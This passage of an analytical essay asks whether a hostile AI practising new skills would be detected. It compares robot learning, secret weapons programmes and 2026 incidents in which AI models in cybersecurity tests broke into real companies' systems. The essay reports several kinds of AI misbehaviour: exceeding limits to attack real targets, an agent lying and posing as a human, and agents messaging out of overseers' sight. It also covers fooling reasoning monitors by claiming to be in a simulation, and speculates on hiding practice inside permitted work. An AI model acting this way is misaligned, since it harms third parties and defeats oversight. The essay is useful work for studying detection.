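Adesiji and colleagues found that the enhancement factor tends to peak at 10 to 20 experiments per dimension. Each adjustable quantity, such as a temperature or the amount of an ingredient, is one dimension, so the peak for a recipe with five of them would come at 50 to 100 experiments. The factor is lower early on because the algorithm has few results to learn from, and lower after a very long search because even random choice will have found some good recipes.

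Choosing each experiment based on the last result also makes it harder to run them all at once. Suppose an algorithm needs 60 one-day experiments if it sees each result before choosing the next. Running all 60 at once would take a day, but the algorithm would lose the guidance that made 60 enough. Six rounds of ten would take six days and keep much of that guidance. GPT-5 did something similar on a far larger scale. An AI in a hurry could accept some wasted experiments if it had the materials and nobody objected to the extra spending.

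### Robots in practice

Learning by trying is harder to speed up for robots. Each physical attempt takes as long as the movement itself, and then a person or machine has to put the objects back. Simulation avoids both delays, but a robot that has learned to push a simulated block may fail with a real one because the friction is different. Roboticists call this problem the gap between simulation and reality.

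*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes robots that practised on real objects, and how much they depended on people. A robot that failed for too long deteriorated quickly and then hardly ever recovered. The researchers used three kinds of human help:

- An operator watched where the robot was weak and recorded extra demonstrations of those situations.
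- The operator put the robot and objects back into positions from which it often failed, so that it practised the hard parts.
- When the robot couldn't find the right movement at all, a person guided it through.

The last kind of help greatly accelerated learning. A robot that never succeeds can't learn much from its failures, because it has no way to determine which attempts were better. Human teachers solve that problem, but they also see every failure. A hostile AI would need either unsuspecting helpers or robots already skilled enough to start practising alone.

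A robot can learn more from a failed attempt if it can work out what it should have done. *Learning from Failure* (2026) tested a method for this on seven real tasks with two kinds of robot. Models trained partly on videos of people predict the results of different movements at the point of failure. The robot then trains on its successful attempts and on the movement with the best predicted outcome. This improved the robots more than other ways of generating corrections from the same failures, and could reduce the need for a person to show them the right movement.

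In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), much of the robot's improvement came from a learned world model, a program that predicts what the robot's camera will show after a movement. The robot first learned from examples and then trained on feedback from these predictions. Its average failure rate on four real tasks fell from about 57% to 25%. The researchers could therefore move some of the learning into a computer and still get a large gain on physical objects. But the robot continued to fail one attempt in four, and anyone in the room could have seen those failures.

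An AI can also learn where a simulation is unreliable. In his newsletter, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which researchers gave models simulators that were wrong in different ways. A couple of the strongest models measured where the simulator was accurate and adjusted their estimates, while older and open-weight models didn't notice the problem. This ability reduces the danger from a bad simulation, but the AI still needs some reliable observations to check the simulation against. It also has to check the right thing, which would have been hard for the designers who tested their camera only on green circuit boards.

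### What a fleet can share

A fleet of robots can gather experience much faster than one robot. Each robot records what its sensors detected, how it moved and whether it succeeded. A central computer combines the records, trains an improved version of the control program and sends it to every robot. All the robots can then learn from one robot's mistake without having to repeat it.

In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016), Levine and colleagues at Google had between 6 and 14 robot arms practise picking up objects. The arms made about 800,000 attempts in two months. At the same pace, a single arm would have needed between one year and a little over two. Using several arms shortened the learning time but did not reduce the number of attempts, which was far more than a child needs.

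Robots can also share what they learn only as often as they receive updates. If 100 robots receive a faulty program in the morning and the next update comes at night, all 100 may make the same mistake that day. Differences between robots limit sharing too, since a correction for one worn gripper may be wrong for another. But a program that has learned from many slightly different robots should work better on a new one.

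A larger fleet produces the same failures in fewer days, and possibly in more places, but it doesn't make any particular failure easier to hide. In a locked warehouse, the only witnesses might be a few technicians who expect robots to drop things. In people's homes, thousands of customers might each see one dropped cup, and the company that collects the recordings would be the first to see a pattern.

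## Secret weapons programmes: how long learning stayed hidden

None of the AI systems in those experiments was trying to avoid attention. The closest historical comparison is governments and groups that developed weapons in secret. They had to learn by doing while spies, inspectors, police or neighbours might notice them.

Dennis argued in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in a CIA journal in 2013, that missing know-how probably won't stop an illicit nuclear programme but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, which gives other countries time to think and act. History supports the claim about time fairly well, but it is much less clear that outsiders notice the failures or use the time.

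### Rebuilding a bomb that already existed

The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy an American design for their first atomic bombs, and both took longer than the original project, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper summary of their research. If written instructions were enough, both countries should have been faster than the Americans, who started with none.

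The Soviet Union had the better documents. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb, but copying it still took four years. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* quotes the project's scientific leader, Yuli Khariton, as saying that his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Khariton first asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. The documents did make the Soviet team confident enough to pursue fewer approaches at once.

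Britain had fewer documents but more experience. More than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some helped write a manual from memory. In 1944 planners expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by early 1952 it had more than 5,000, including over 1,000 working on the weapon. The project took five years. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master it.

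These times include much more than relearning. The Soviet Union had to create an atomic industry in a country devastated by war, and in Britain other organisations were reluctant to release skilled staff to the weapons programme. As with the cranes at the Liberty shipyards, some of the delay would have remained even if everyone had known exactly what to do.

MacKenzie found that the first test seems to have worked in every country that followed the United States up to the early 1990s, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. Livermore, a second US weapons laboratory, had full access to Los Alamos's documents, but its first two tests, both in 1953, failed. It had chosen designs unlike anything Los Alamos had built. The other countries also had plenty of failures, but in workshops and laboratories, out of sight. A hostile AI that stuck closely to proven technology might likewise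 need years of practice without ever failing in public.

Outsiders could predict how long this work would take better than they could track its progress. According to War on the Rocks, the president of DuPont told US officials in June 1945 that the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years. His company had just built a plutonium plant with the help of more than 10,000 other firms, so he knew how much work was involved. The first Soviet test came four years and three months after the officials first heard of his estimate. But in mid-1949 the CIA still thought the most likely date was 1953, and the United States learned of that August's test when an aircraft collected radioactive dust a few days later.

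### Programmes that slowed down

*Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012) found that later nuclear weapons programmes took longer than earlier ones, even though nuclear technology had spread. All seven countries that started a dedicated project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by 2012, after about 17 years on average.

An average of three programmes is a poor guide to how long the next one would take, especially when their lengths differ this widely. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans gives 5 years for South Africa, 18 for Pakistan and 29 for North Korea. The start dates are also uncertain. MacKenzie dates the start of South Africa's programme three years earlier, which would raise its total to 8 years.

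Hymans attributes most of the slowdown to bad management by authoritarian governments. In Iraq in 1987, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law asked the head of one team how long it would take to get a machine running. The engineer expected it to take two years, but he was afraid to say so and answered one. He was given 45 days. The team rushed, and an expensive part cracked on its first test run.

An AI working with copies of itself might avoid this kind of delay, because copies that shared its aims would have no reason to lie about their progress. If it depended on people it had threatened or deceived, it could easily become the kind of manager Hymans describes.

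### Moving the work, with the people who knew it

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biosecurity researcher, interviewed former scientists, technicians and managers from the US and Soviet biological weapons programmes. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet laboratory that opened in the 1970s. Its staff spent about five years learning the work, even though they included leading civilian experts and were trained by weapons scientists from an older site. American veterans, whose programme had started with nobody to teach it, told her they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough. They were recalling when they felt confident, so this may overstate how long they needed to make something usable.

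The Soviet government moved biological weapons work from a military site in Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. NTI's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center* reports that core specialists and equipment moved between 1984 and 1987, and that the new site had developed its own weapon by 1988. Even with experienced people, the move took around four years. Biological work seems harder to move than bomber production was at Fort Worth and Renton, which is consistent with Pisano's findings on biotechnology.

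*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, describes the same pattern. Both superpowers had long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites or teams. In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel studied a former production site in Kazakhstan and concluded that money, recipes and equipment could not replace its staff's accumulated experience.

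Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* that hiding a programme restricts the spread of knowledge inside it, because people who could help each other aren't allowed to talk. Soviet authorities deliberately limited contact between their institutes and then had great trouble scaling up what the laboratories had developed. These histories suggest that secrecy mainly slows organisations that have to keep secrets from their own members, but they don't show how much it would slow an AI. Copies of one AI could tell each other everything, although they would have to keep secrets from their human helpers.

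These delays may also shrink as technology improves. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. In the same roundtable, Lynn Eden asks whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's conclusions will still hold with newer gene-editing tools. We can't assume that a delay seen in 1975 would also apply to an AI that buys its equipment in 2026.

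### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group that spent about five years trying to kill people with biological and chemical weapons. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reconstructed its programmes, including earlier attacks that few people had heard of. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the study drew on extensive interviews with key members, some of them on death row. The main attempts before the group's best-known attack were these:

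- **April 1990:** Shortly after losing badly in a general election, the group released what it believed was a biological weapon in and around Tokyo. Nobody fell ill or noticed.
- **June 1993:** It tried again around the time of the Crown Prince's wedding, with no effect.
- **Late June and early July 1993:** It released bacteria from the roof of its building in Kameido, in eastern Tokyo. They were a harmless variety, but the neighbours noticed a terrible smell.
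- **November and December 1993:** It twice tried to kill the leader of a rival religious organisation with sarin, a nerve agent. The second attempt badly poisoned one of its own members.
- **May 1994:** It tried to murder a lawyer who was helping people to leave the group. He survived.
- **June 1994:** It released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a case against it. The attack killed eight people, one of them years later, and injured hundreds.

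Neighbours in Kameido complained about a smell, and local officials came to investigate. The group refused to let them in, so the officials collected samples outside, including some liquid. Because they were investigating a smell, they had no reason to test for a weapon. Scientists identified the bacteria in the liquid only after the group had become notorious.

After Matsumoto, it was clear that something serious had happened, but the police suspected the wrong person. They focused on a local man who kept chemicals at home. He had reported the incident, which had left his wife in a coma.

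In July 1994 villagers near Mount Fuji complained about fumes from one of Aum's compounds. Police took soil from the area, and by November a laboratory had found traces linked to sarin. A newspaper published the finding on 1 January 1995. The group then dismantled its production equipment and destroyed most of its stock. Police prepared to raid its buildings on 22 March, but sympathisers in the armed forces warned the group. It hurriedly made more sarin and attacked the Tokyo underground on 20 March, hoping to disrupt the raids. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the toll at 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injuries.

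The newspaper report did some good, because without it the group would have had more, and probably better, sarin. But the police response also gave the group a reason to strike early. A hostile AI that realised people were about to shut it down might also strike early.

The police had not acted sooner partly because Aum's legal status as a religious organisation made them cautious. The smell, the gas attack and the fumes had also occurred in three different prefectures, each with its own police force, so no single force had all the evidence, and making sarin was not a crime in Japan until April 1995. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade the group. According to Eden and colleagues, it had lost know-how by moving work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

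### Explanations that held long enough

The first test of an atomic bomb, on 16 July 1945, lit up the sky over much of New Mexico and rattled windows more than 100 miles away. The US Army had a cover story ready. It announced that an ammunition store had exploded at a remote part of an air base, that nobody had died, and that a few civilians might have to be moved because of gas shells, depending on the weather. Local newspapers printed this. The public learned the true cause three weeks later, after the bombing of Hiroshima.

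That story had to last only 21 days, but the Manhattan Project as a whole had to stay secret for three years, with more than 100,000 employees. Most of them knew little beyond their own task. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wasteful war spending, began asking about one of the plants. He had noticed something real and had the authority to pursue it, but when the Secretary of War asked him to stop, he trusted him and did.

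The Soviet Union kept up a cover story for much longer. In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk. Infection Control Today's *TGen, NAU Study Generates Soviet Anthrax Pathogen Genome* reports that nearly 70 people died because a faulty filter had let spores escape from a weapons facility. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reports that for ten years officials blamed diseased meat or natural causes. This was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and foreign scientists couldn't visit to check.

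US officials suspected the truth by early 1980. But according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the United States declined to complain formally under the treaty that banned such weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had found the meat story credible in the 1980s, led a team to the city in 1992, where they interviewed doctors and visited cemeteries. Their 1994 study traced the release to the military site and identified the day it happened.

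Western analysts had also made the opposite mistake. Some speculated that Soviet scientists had genetically modified the bacteria to make them deadlier, a claim that took 37 years to disprove. This is a common problem with the fifth premise. People can correctly suspect that something is wrong but lack the evidence to convince others, or misjudge how serious it is. The accident didn't end the work, which resumed at Stepnogorsk.

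### Signs that had nothing to do with failure

Iraq hid most of a ten-year nuclear programme that cost $1 billion. International inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared, and were shocked to find many large, well-equipped undeclared sites after the 1991 Gulf War. Hymans reports that outsiders were becoming suspicious by the end of the 1980s because Iraq bought sensitive materials so blatantly on the black market. The failed test run of 1987 had not alerted them because it happened indoors.

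Foreign governments then overcorrected. US analysts wrongly concluded that Iraq had restarted its weapons programmes after the war, which helped bring about the invasion of 2003. In the 1990s, most official US and Israeli estimates were that Iran would have nuclear weapons by 2000. When that didn't happen, the forecast moved to 2005, then 2010, then 2015. Experts even disagree about whether some programmes existed. A widely used dataset lists Argentina as having sought the bomb, but Hymans, who studied the case in detail, says it never did. Anyone trying to spot a hostile AI would face the same trade-off, because the more readily they treat odd behaviour as hostile, the more false alarms they will have to investigate.

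Secrecy can itself be a sign of a weapons programme. Ord (2022) examines when secrecy in the atomic programmes worked, when it failed and when it backfired. In the classic example of secrecy backfiring, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, looked through Western journals early in 1942 for reactions to a discovery about nuclear fission that he had helped to make. He found none, and the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

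Flyorov was right, but spies had discovered the Western research before he did. MacKenzie and Spinardi date Soviet knowledge of it to September 1941. His method also depended on knowing what should have been in the journals. Someone could use it on an AI that suddenly stopped showing an ability, provided they had kept good records of what it could do before.

Satellites and informants have exposed other programmes. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed it, and international pressure made South Africa abandon the site. But South Africa didn't need the test, because it trusted a design it had never exploded, as the Americans had with the gun-type bomb. It built six weapons before giving them up voluntarily. Israel had more success in 2007, when it bombed a secret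 reactor in Syria before the reactor could operate.

North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, is the clearest example of a public failure. The government announced it in advance, earthquake sensors around the world recorded it, and experts quickly worked out that it had largely fizzled. The United Nations imposed sanctions within a week. North Korea tested again in 2009, and it now has a nuclear arsenal.

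### What the cases have in common

| Case | Years of work | Visible failures | First outside suspicion | Correct explanation | Effective response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–45 | None, though the 1945 test was widely seen | 1941, by Soviet spies | Public in August 1945 | None before use |
| Soviet biological weapons | About 60 | Sverdlovsk, 1979 | By early 1980 | 1992–94 | None until about 1990, after a defection |
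| Iraq, nuclear | About 10 | None outside the programme | Late 1980s, from purchases | 1991 | Inspections after the Gulf War |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 1990–95 | Smells and fumes, 1993–94; Matsumoto, 1994 | Mid-1994 | November 1994 to March 1995 | Raids two days after the Tokyo attack |
| South Africa, nuclear | 5 or 8 | None | By 1977 | 1977 for the test site | Stopped the test but not the weapons |
| North Korea, nuclear | 29 | Failed test, 2006 | 1980s | Within days | None |

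Nobody in these cases saw a trial fail, understood what it meant and stopped the programme in time. Aum came closest, because its own leaks left the traces in the soil. Most of the other useful evidence came from spies, defectors, satellites and purchases, and would have existed even if every trial had succeeded.

It would be a mistake to conclude that failures almost never give programmes away. Suppose each of Aum's six failed attempts before Matsumoto had a 30% chance of leading the police to stop it. The chance of getting through all six would have been

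$$0.7^6 \approx 0.12.$$

Out of 100 groups like Aum, the police would have stopped about 88, most of them before anyone had died, and few people would remember those groups. The other 12 would be famous, each with a history in which every warning was missed. Aum's history would therefore look the same whether such warnings usually led the police to stop a group or hardly ever did.

Lists of programmes are also biased in the opposite direction, because they include only those that were discovered, which makes eventual detection look certain. Hymans calls all such lists quite unreliable, partly because governments still conceal what they did, and notes that Syria's project became known only in 2007. A nuclear programme needs large buildings and many employees, so probably few have stayed hidden for good. Small efforts are easier to hide. Aum's attacks of 1990 came to light because its members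 confessed after their arrest for later crimes. If the group had given up in 1992, those attacks might still be unknown.

### Where an AI would differ

An AI could avoid some of the signs that exposed these programmes. Fuchs passed on American secrets because he sympathised with the Soviet Union, and a scientist who defected in 1989 gave the West its first detailed inside account of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Copies of a misaligned AI might have no such divided loyalties. An AI that sought power mainly by digital means also wouldn't need the suspicious purchases and buildings that gave Iraq and Syria away. And if it practised inside permitted work, it wouldn't have to invent excuses for its failures, as Aum did for the smell.

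In other ways an AI would be much easier to investigate. The Soviet Union kept foreign scientists out of Sverdlovsk for 13 years, but a company doesn't need anyone's permission to inspect an AI running on its own computers. The company can record everything the AI does, test whether a copy behaves the same way in a similar situation, and switch the AI off without fighting a war. It would lose much of this advantage if the AI escaped to computers elsewhere.

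The people watching an AI would also know more about what to look for. AI developers already test for deception and sabotage, whereas nobody in Kameido in 1993 had heard of a religious group with biological weapons. Officials there had a sample containing the evidence but didn't know it was worth testing. AI developers could make a similar mistake, because they too have to decide which of many odd results deserve a closer look.

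## Deployed AI systems: visible failures and how people responded

In 2026 several AI developers discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. As far as anyone can tell, none of the models was trying to take power. But the break-ins were real and unwanted, and the published dates are enough to work out how long people took to notice them.

### Who noticed the break-ins

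Developers measure how dangerous a model could be to computer networks by asking it to break into an invented company's systems. Anthropic told its models that the exercise was a simulation with no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open, and some of the models attacked real organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents that the company found by checking its own records. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic started checking its records two days later, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed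 anything.

The search missed a fourth incident, from January. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic reports that staff came across it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

| Developer | Break-in | Noticed | Made public | What followed |
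|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January | August | September | A much wider search of old records |
| Anthropic | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | A halt to cybersecurity tests, then new monitoring |
| Google | May | By the end of July | 18 September | No disclosure until a newspaper asked |
| OpenAI | July | By 16 July | 21 July | A pause in some training, then new monitoring |
| Meta | Not published | By 5 August | 5 August | An investigation |

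Willison (2026), a programmer who logs such incidents on his blog, dates the attack on Hugging Face to the five days up to 13 July. Hugging Face reported it on 16 July, before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. So the victim exposed the first case, which led Anthropic to look for others.

Google, by contrast, confirmed Gemini's break-ins only after The Wall Street Journal got in touch, according to Willison. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of them at the end of July and saw no need to disclose them. Google's reasons were that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that the model reportedly took no information.

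Meta disclosed its case within a week of Anthropic's first report. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes the testing company, Irregular, as saying that the cause was the same error Anthropic had already described. Irregular had also run the tests behind the Anthropic and Google incidents and one of OpenAI's, so the warnings from these developers came partly from one contractor's set-up and were not fully independent.

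Outsiders sometimes stopped the harm without knowing that an AI had caused it. One of Anthropic's models published a harmful file, and the website's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour. In late July the UK government's AI Security Institute ran tests in which it deliberately gave models internet access. Willison describes how a member of the public warned that one agent's contribution to a software project was malicious. The agent denied this and used a second account, posing as another person, to support its denial. The attempt still failed, because the maintainers only had to judge the software and didn't need to know who or what had written it.

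The delay between an incident and its discovery seems to have shrunk, from about seven months for the January case to 15 minutes for one at OpenAI in September. Developers had added monitoring by then, which probably explains much of the improvement. But the comparison also exaggerates the improvement, because it leaves out recent incidents that haven't been discovered yet. A September break-in that takes seven months to find won't be known until April 2027.

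### How the explanation changed

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models had often written in their reasoning that the targets were part of a simulation. The company accepted that reasoning as sincere, but by September it thought this had been a mistake.

The investigators restarted the models at different points in the records and changed the evidence they saw. For Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, stronger signs that the targets were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the investigators showed single pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the history of the task, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

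Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had pursued its task recklessly. Another model stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it did. That makes the incidents a fairly easy test of the fifth premise, that people recognise failures for what they are. Yet the company took about six weeks to replace its first explanation, even though it had complete records and could rerun the models as often as it liked. The first explanation blamed the set-up, which might have helped a hostile AI, because the company would then have repaired the set-up and kept the model.

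Automated monitoring had a similar weakness. Anthropic tested several monitors on the old records. Those designed to block dangerous actions as they happened caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

In a simulated version of the scenario, newer models took seriously harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models took such action only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. Nobody can be sure what they would do on a real network.

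### Pauses, and what came after them

OpenAI slowed down after the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that the company had paused parts of its work on Astra, its latest model, but still intended to release it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a hold on OpenAI's largest training run. The 20% is the extra computing power that the new monitoring needs for the work it covers.

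According to Fortune (2026), the monitoring was supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes and pause the work automatically if they couldn't resolve the alert in that time. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The company was preparing to release it with stronger safeguards.

On 20 September a model in training reached the live internet, which OpenAI had meant to block. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. In a total of two and three-quarter hours, an AI working ten times as fast as a person could do more than 27 hours of human work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI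 agents escaped*, points out that the company had upgraded its security after the Hugging Face incident, but not enough.

OpenAI at first stopped only the affected training run. It later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools (quoted in IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The public heard about the pause on 25 September. Only hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites that summer (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

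OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October.

Some of the changes outlasted the delays. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's protections. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document why a training run is safe before they continue it. In October the company's chief strategy officer, quoted by Willison, said new monitoring lets staff stop training immediately if a model reaches the internet in ways it shouldn't. If that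 works in a real emergency, it would remove most of the delay seen on 20 September, though someone would still have to order the stop.

### Robotaxis and the power to withdraw a permit

Driverless taxis have a longer public record than AI agents. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

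California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the accident. It said the cars were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented their safety. The department also said Cruise had not initially shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States, and then recalled 950 cars to change their software. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

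The regulator's response was about as strong as anyone could expect after one failure. Cruise needed the regulator's permission to operate, so the regulator could withdraw it without proving that the car meant harm or waiting for a new law. But the response applied only to Cruise, and its main competitor, Waymo, kept driving in San Francisco and expanded to other cities.

In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation into Waymo after a video showed one of its self-driving cars going around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. School buses in Austin, Texas, had cameras that record vehicles passing illegally. By late November the school district there had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, at least five of them after Waymo had told the district about software changes meant to fix the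 problem.

Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December by updating their software, without taking them off the road. In January 2026 a second federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, began its own investigation. People found the pattern of violations because the buses already had cameras and the law already said what a driver must do. They needed to see several violations before they could tell that the first repair hadn't worked.

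Cruise lost its permission to operate after a severe injury and a dispute about its honesty, while Waymo kept operating through a series of violations in which no child was hurt. The case of a hostile AI that made only small mistakes, and whose operator reported them promptly, would be more like Waymo's.

### The dispute over whether people act on warnings

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (October 2022) that an AI disaster short of takeover would probably not bring about the response people hoped for. He pointed to the response to COVID-19. In gain-of-function research, biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and an escaped virus could cause a pandemic. Soares thought a pandemic that killed millions should have been enough to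 get this research banned, but governments had not banned it, even though few people had a financial interest in it. He expected governments to do even less about AI, because it has a huge industry behind it and the danger is harder to explain.

The comparison is imperfect because scientists disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, so the pandemic never clearly demonstrated what gain-of-function research could do. President Trump did order US agencies in May 2025 to suspend funding for dangerous research of this kind until they had a new policy. The order is some evidence that warnings can eventually work, but it came more than five years after the outbreak began, which suggests that a response within months is unlikely.

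The history of safety law supports the other side. In autumn 1937, a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. By the following June, Congress had passed a law requiring manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created the agency that now regulates US aviation. Both accidents had an obvious cause. Work on the drug law had also begun before the poisonings, and a version had been stuck in Congress since 1933.

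People cite these accidents because they led to famous laws, and even these successful responses took eight months and two years.

In August 2026, the Trump administration discussed a testing scheme with AI companies, but Reuters describes the scheme as voluntary and says it would leave out models whose weights anyone can download. In September, Condon reports, Trump told journalists that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China. Repeated warnings can become familiar before anyone has acted on them. By the time Google's case came out, Willison was joking that Gemini had "finally caught up" with its competitors.

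But the incidents also led to proposals that a worse accident might push through, as the 1937 poisonings pushed through the stalled drug bill. In August a letter published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure rules without waiting for "a more consequential incident". The Office of Representative Lieu promoted an AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and to argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Trump, who thinks fears about AI are overblown, still agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers.

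Soares mainly asked whether a warning would make governments restrain AI development as a whole, and the record so far looks closer to his forecast than to his opponents'. Stopping one hostile AI requires much less. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests the day it found suspicious records, and OpenAI stopped a training run without asking any government. Action by the developer might be enough if the threat were a single system on that developer's computers.

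It would be less reassuring if the same training kept producing models with the same hidden aims. The company would fix the weakness it had noticed each time, but eventually a model might find one that nobody had noticed. An overconfident AI that attacked too early could be a much more alarming warning than anything in 2026, but the response would have to be fast as well as large.

### Practice that people have permitted

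So far, the warnings have come from AI systems doing things their owners didn't want, but most learning involves failures that owners expect and pay for. Reinforcement learning, a standard way to train AI agents, is deliberate trial and error. A model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Along the way, robots drop things, automated laboratories make thousands of poor mixtures, and software agents write programs that don't run.

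A failed attempt at permitted work shows that an AI isn't yet good at it, but doesn't show why the AI might want to be. This is a serious objection to the idea that practice would expose a hostile AI. The cybersecurity tests are an extreme case, because developers asked the models to practise breaking into computers. If one of those models had secretly wanted the skill for itself, its failures in the simulation would have looked the same as the other models' failures.

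The objection also weakens the argument that the need for practice would slow a hostile AI down. People would be supplying the equipment and calendar time for practice before the AI had formed any plan, so it might already have most of the skills it needed when it did form one. If a plan requires 50 week-long trials, one after another, and ordinary work has already covered 40 of them, the remaining practice takes ten weeks instead of almost a year.

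The main reply is that permitted work leaves records. Anthropic could find the January incident in August because it had kept records, whereas the officials who investigated the smell from Aum Shinrikyo had only a few samples.

Reviewing the records is harder than keeping them. The four incidents involved seven runs, and Anthropic's wider search covered 481 million records, so about one record in 69 million belonged to a serious case. A first scan for signs of internet access reduced the total to 9.2 million. At one minute each, people would have needed about 153,000 hours to review those, or 77 people working for a year. Anthropic had Claude review them instead. That is probably the only practical way to review so many records, but it relies on one copy of a model to report another, and a misaligned model might not do so.

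Some messages between agents went unnoticed for a while. Fortune (2026) reports that before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models had used an internal message board to help each other without the company's knowledge. Willison describes how OpenAI agents also exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks on public wikis, websites that anyone can edit. The records were public, but nobody had been looking for messages from AI agents. Outside researchers discovered them, and when the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites, it found activity that had started in May.

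People can also limit what AI systems are allowed to do. OpenAI's ban on live internet access during frontier training prevents a whole kind of practice, whether or not anyone would have noticed it. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out changes that include requirements for outside partners who test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. A developer can also choose not to train a model in a particular skill. But cybersecurity skills are valuable to customers, and developers need to test for them to know how dangerous a model is. Limits like these work best when a model can do its permitted job without the dangerous practice.

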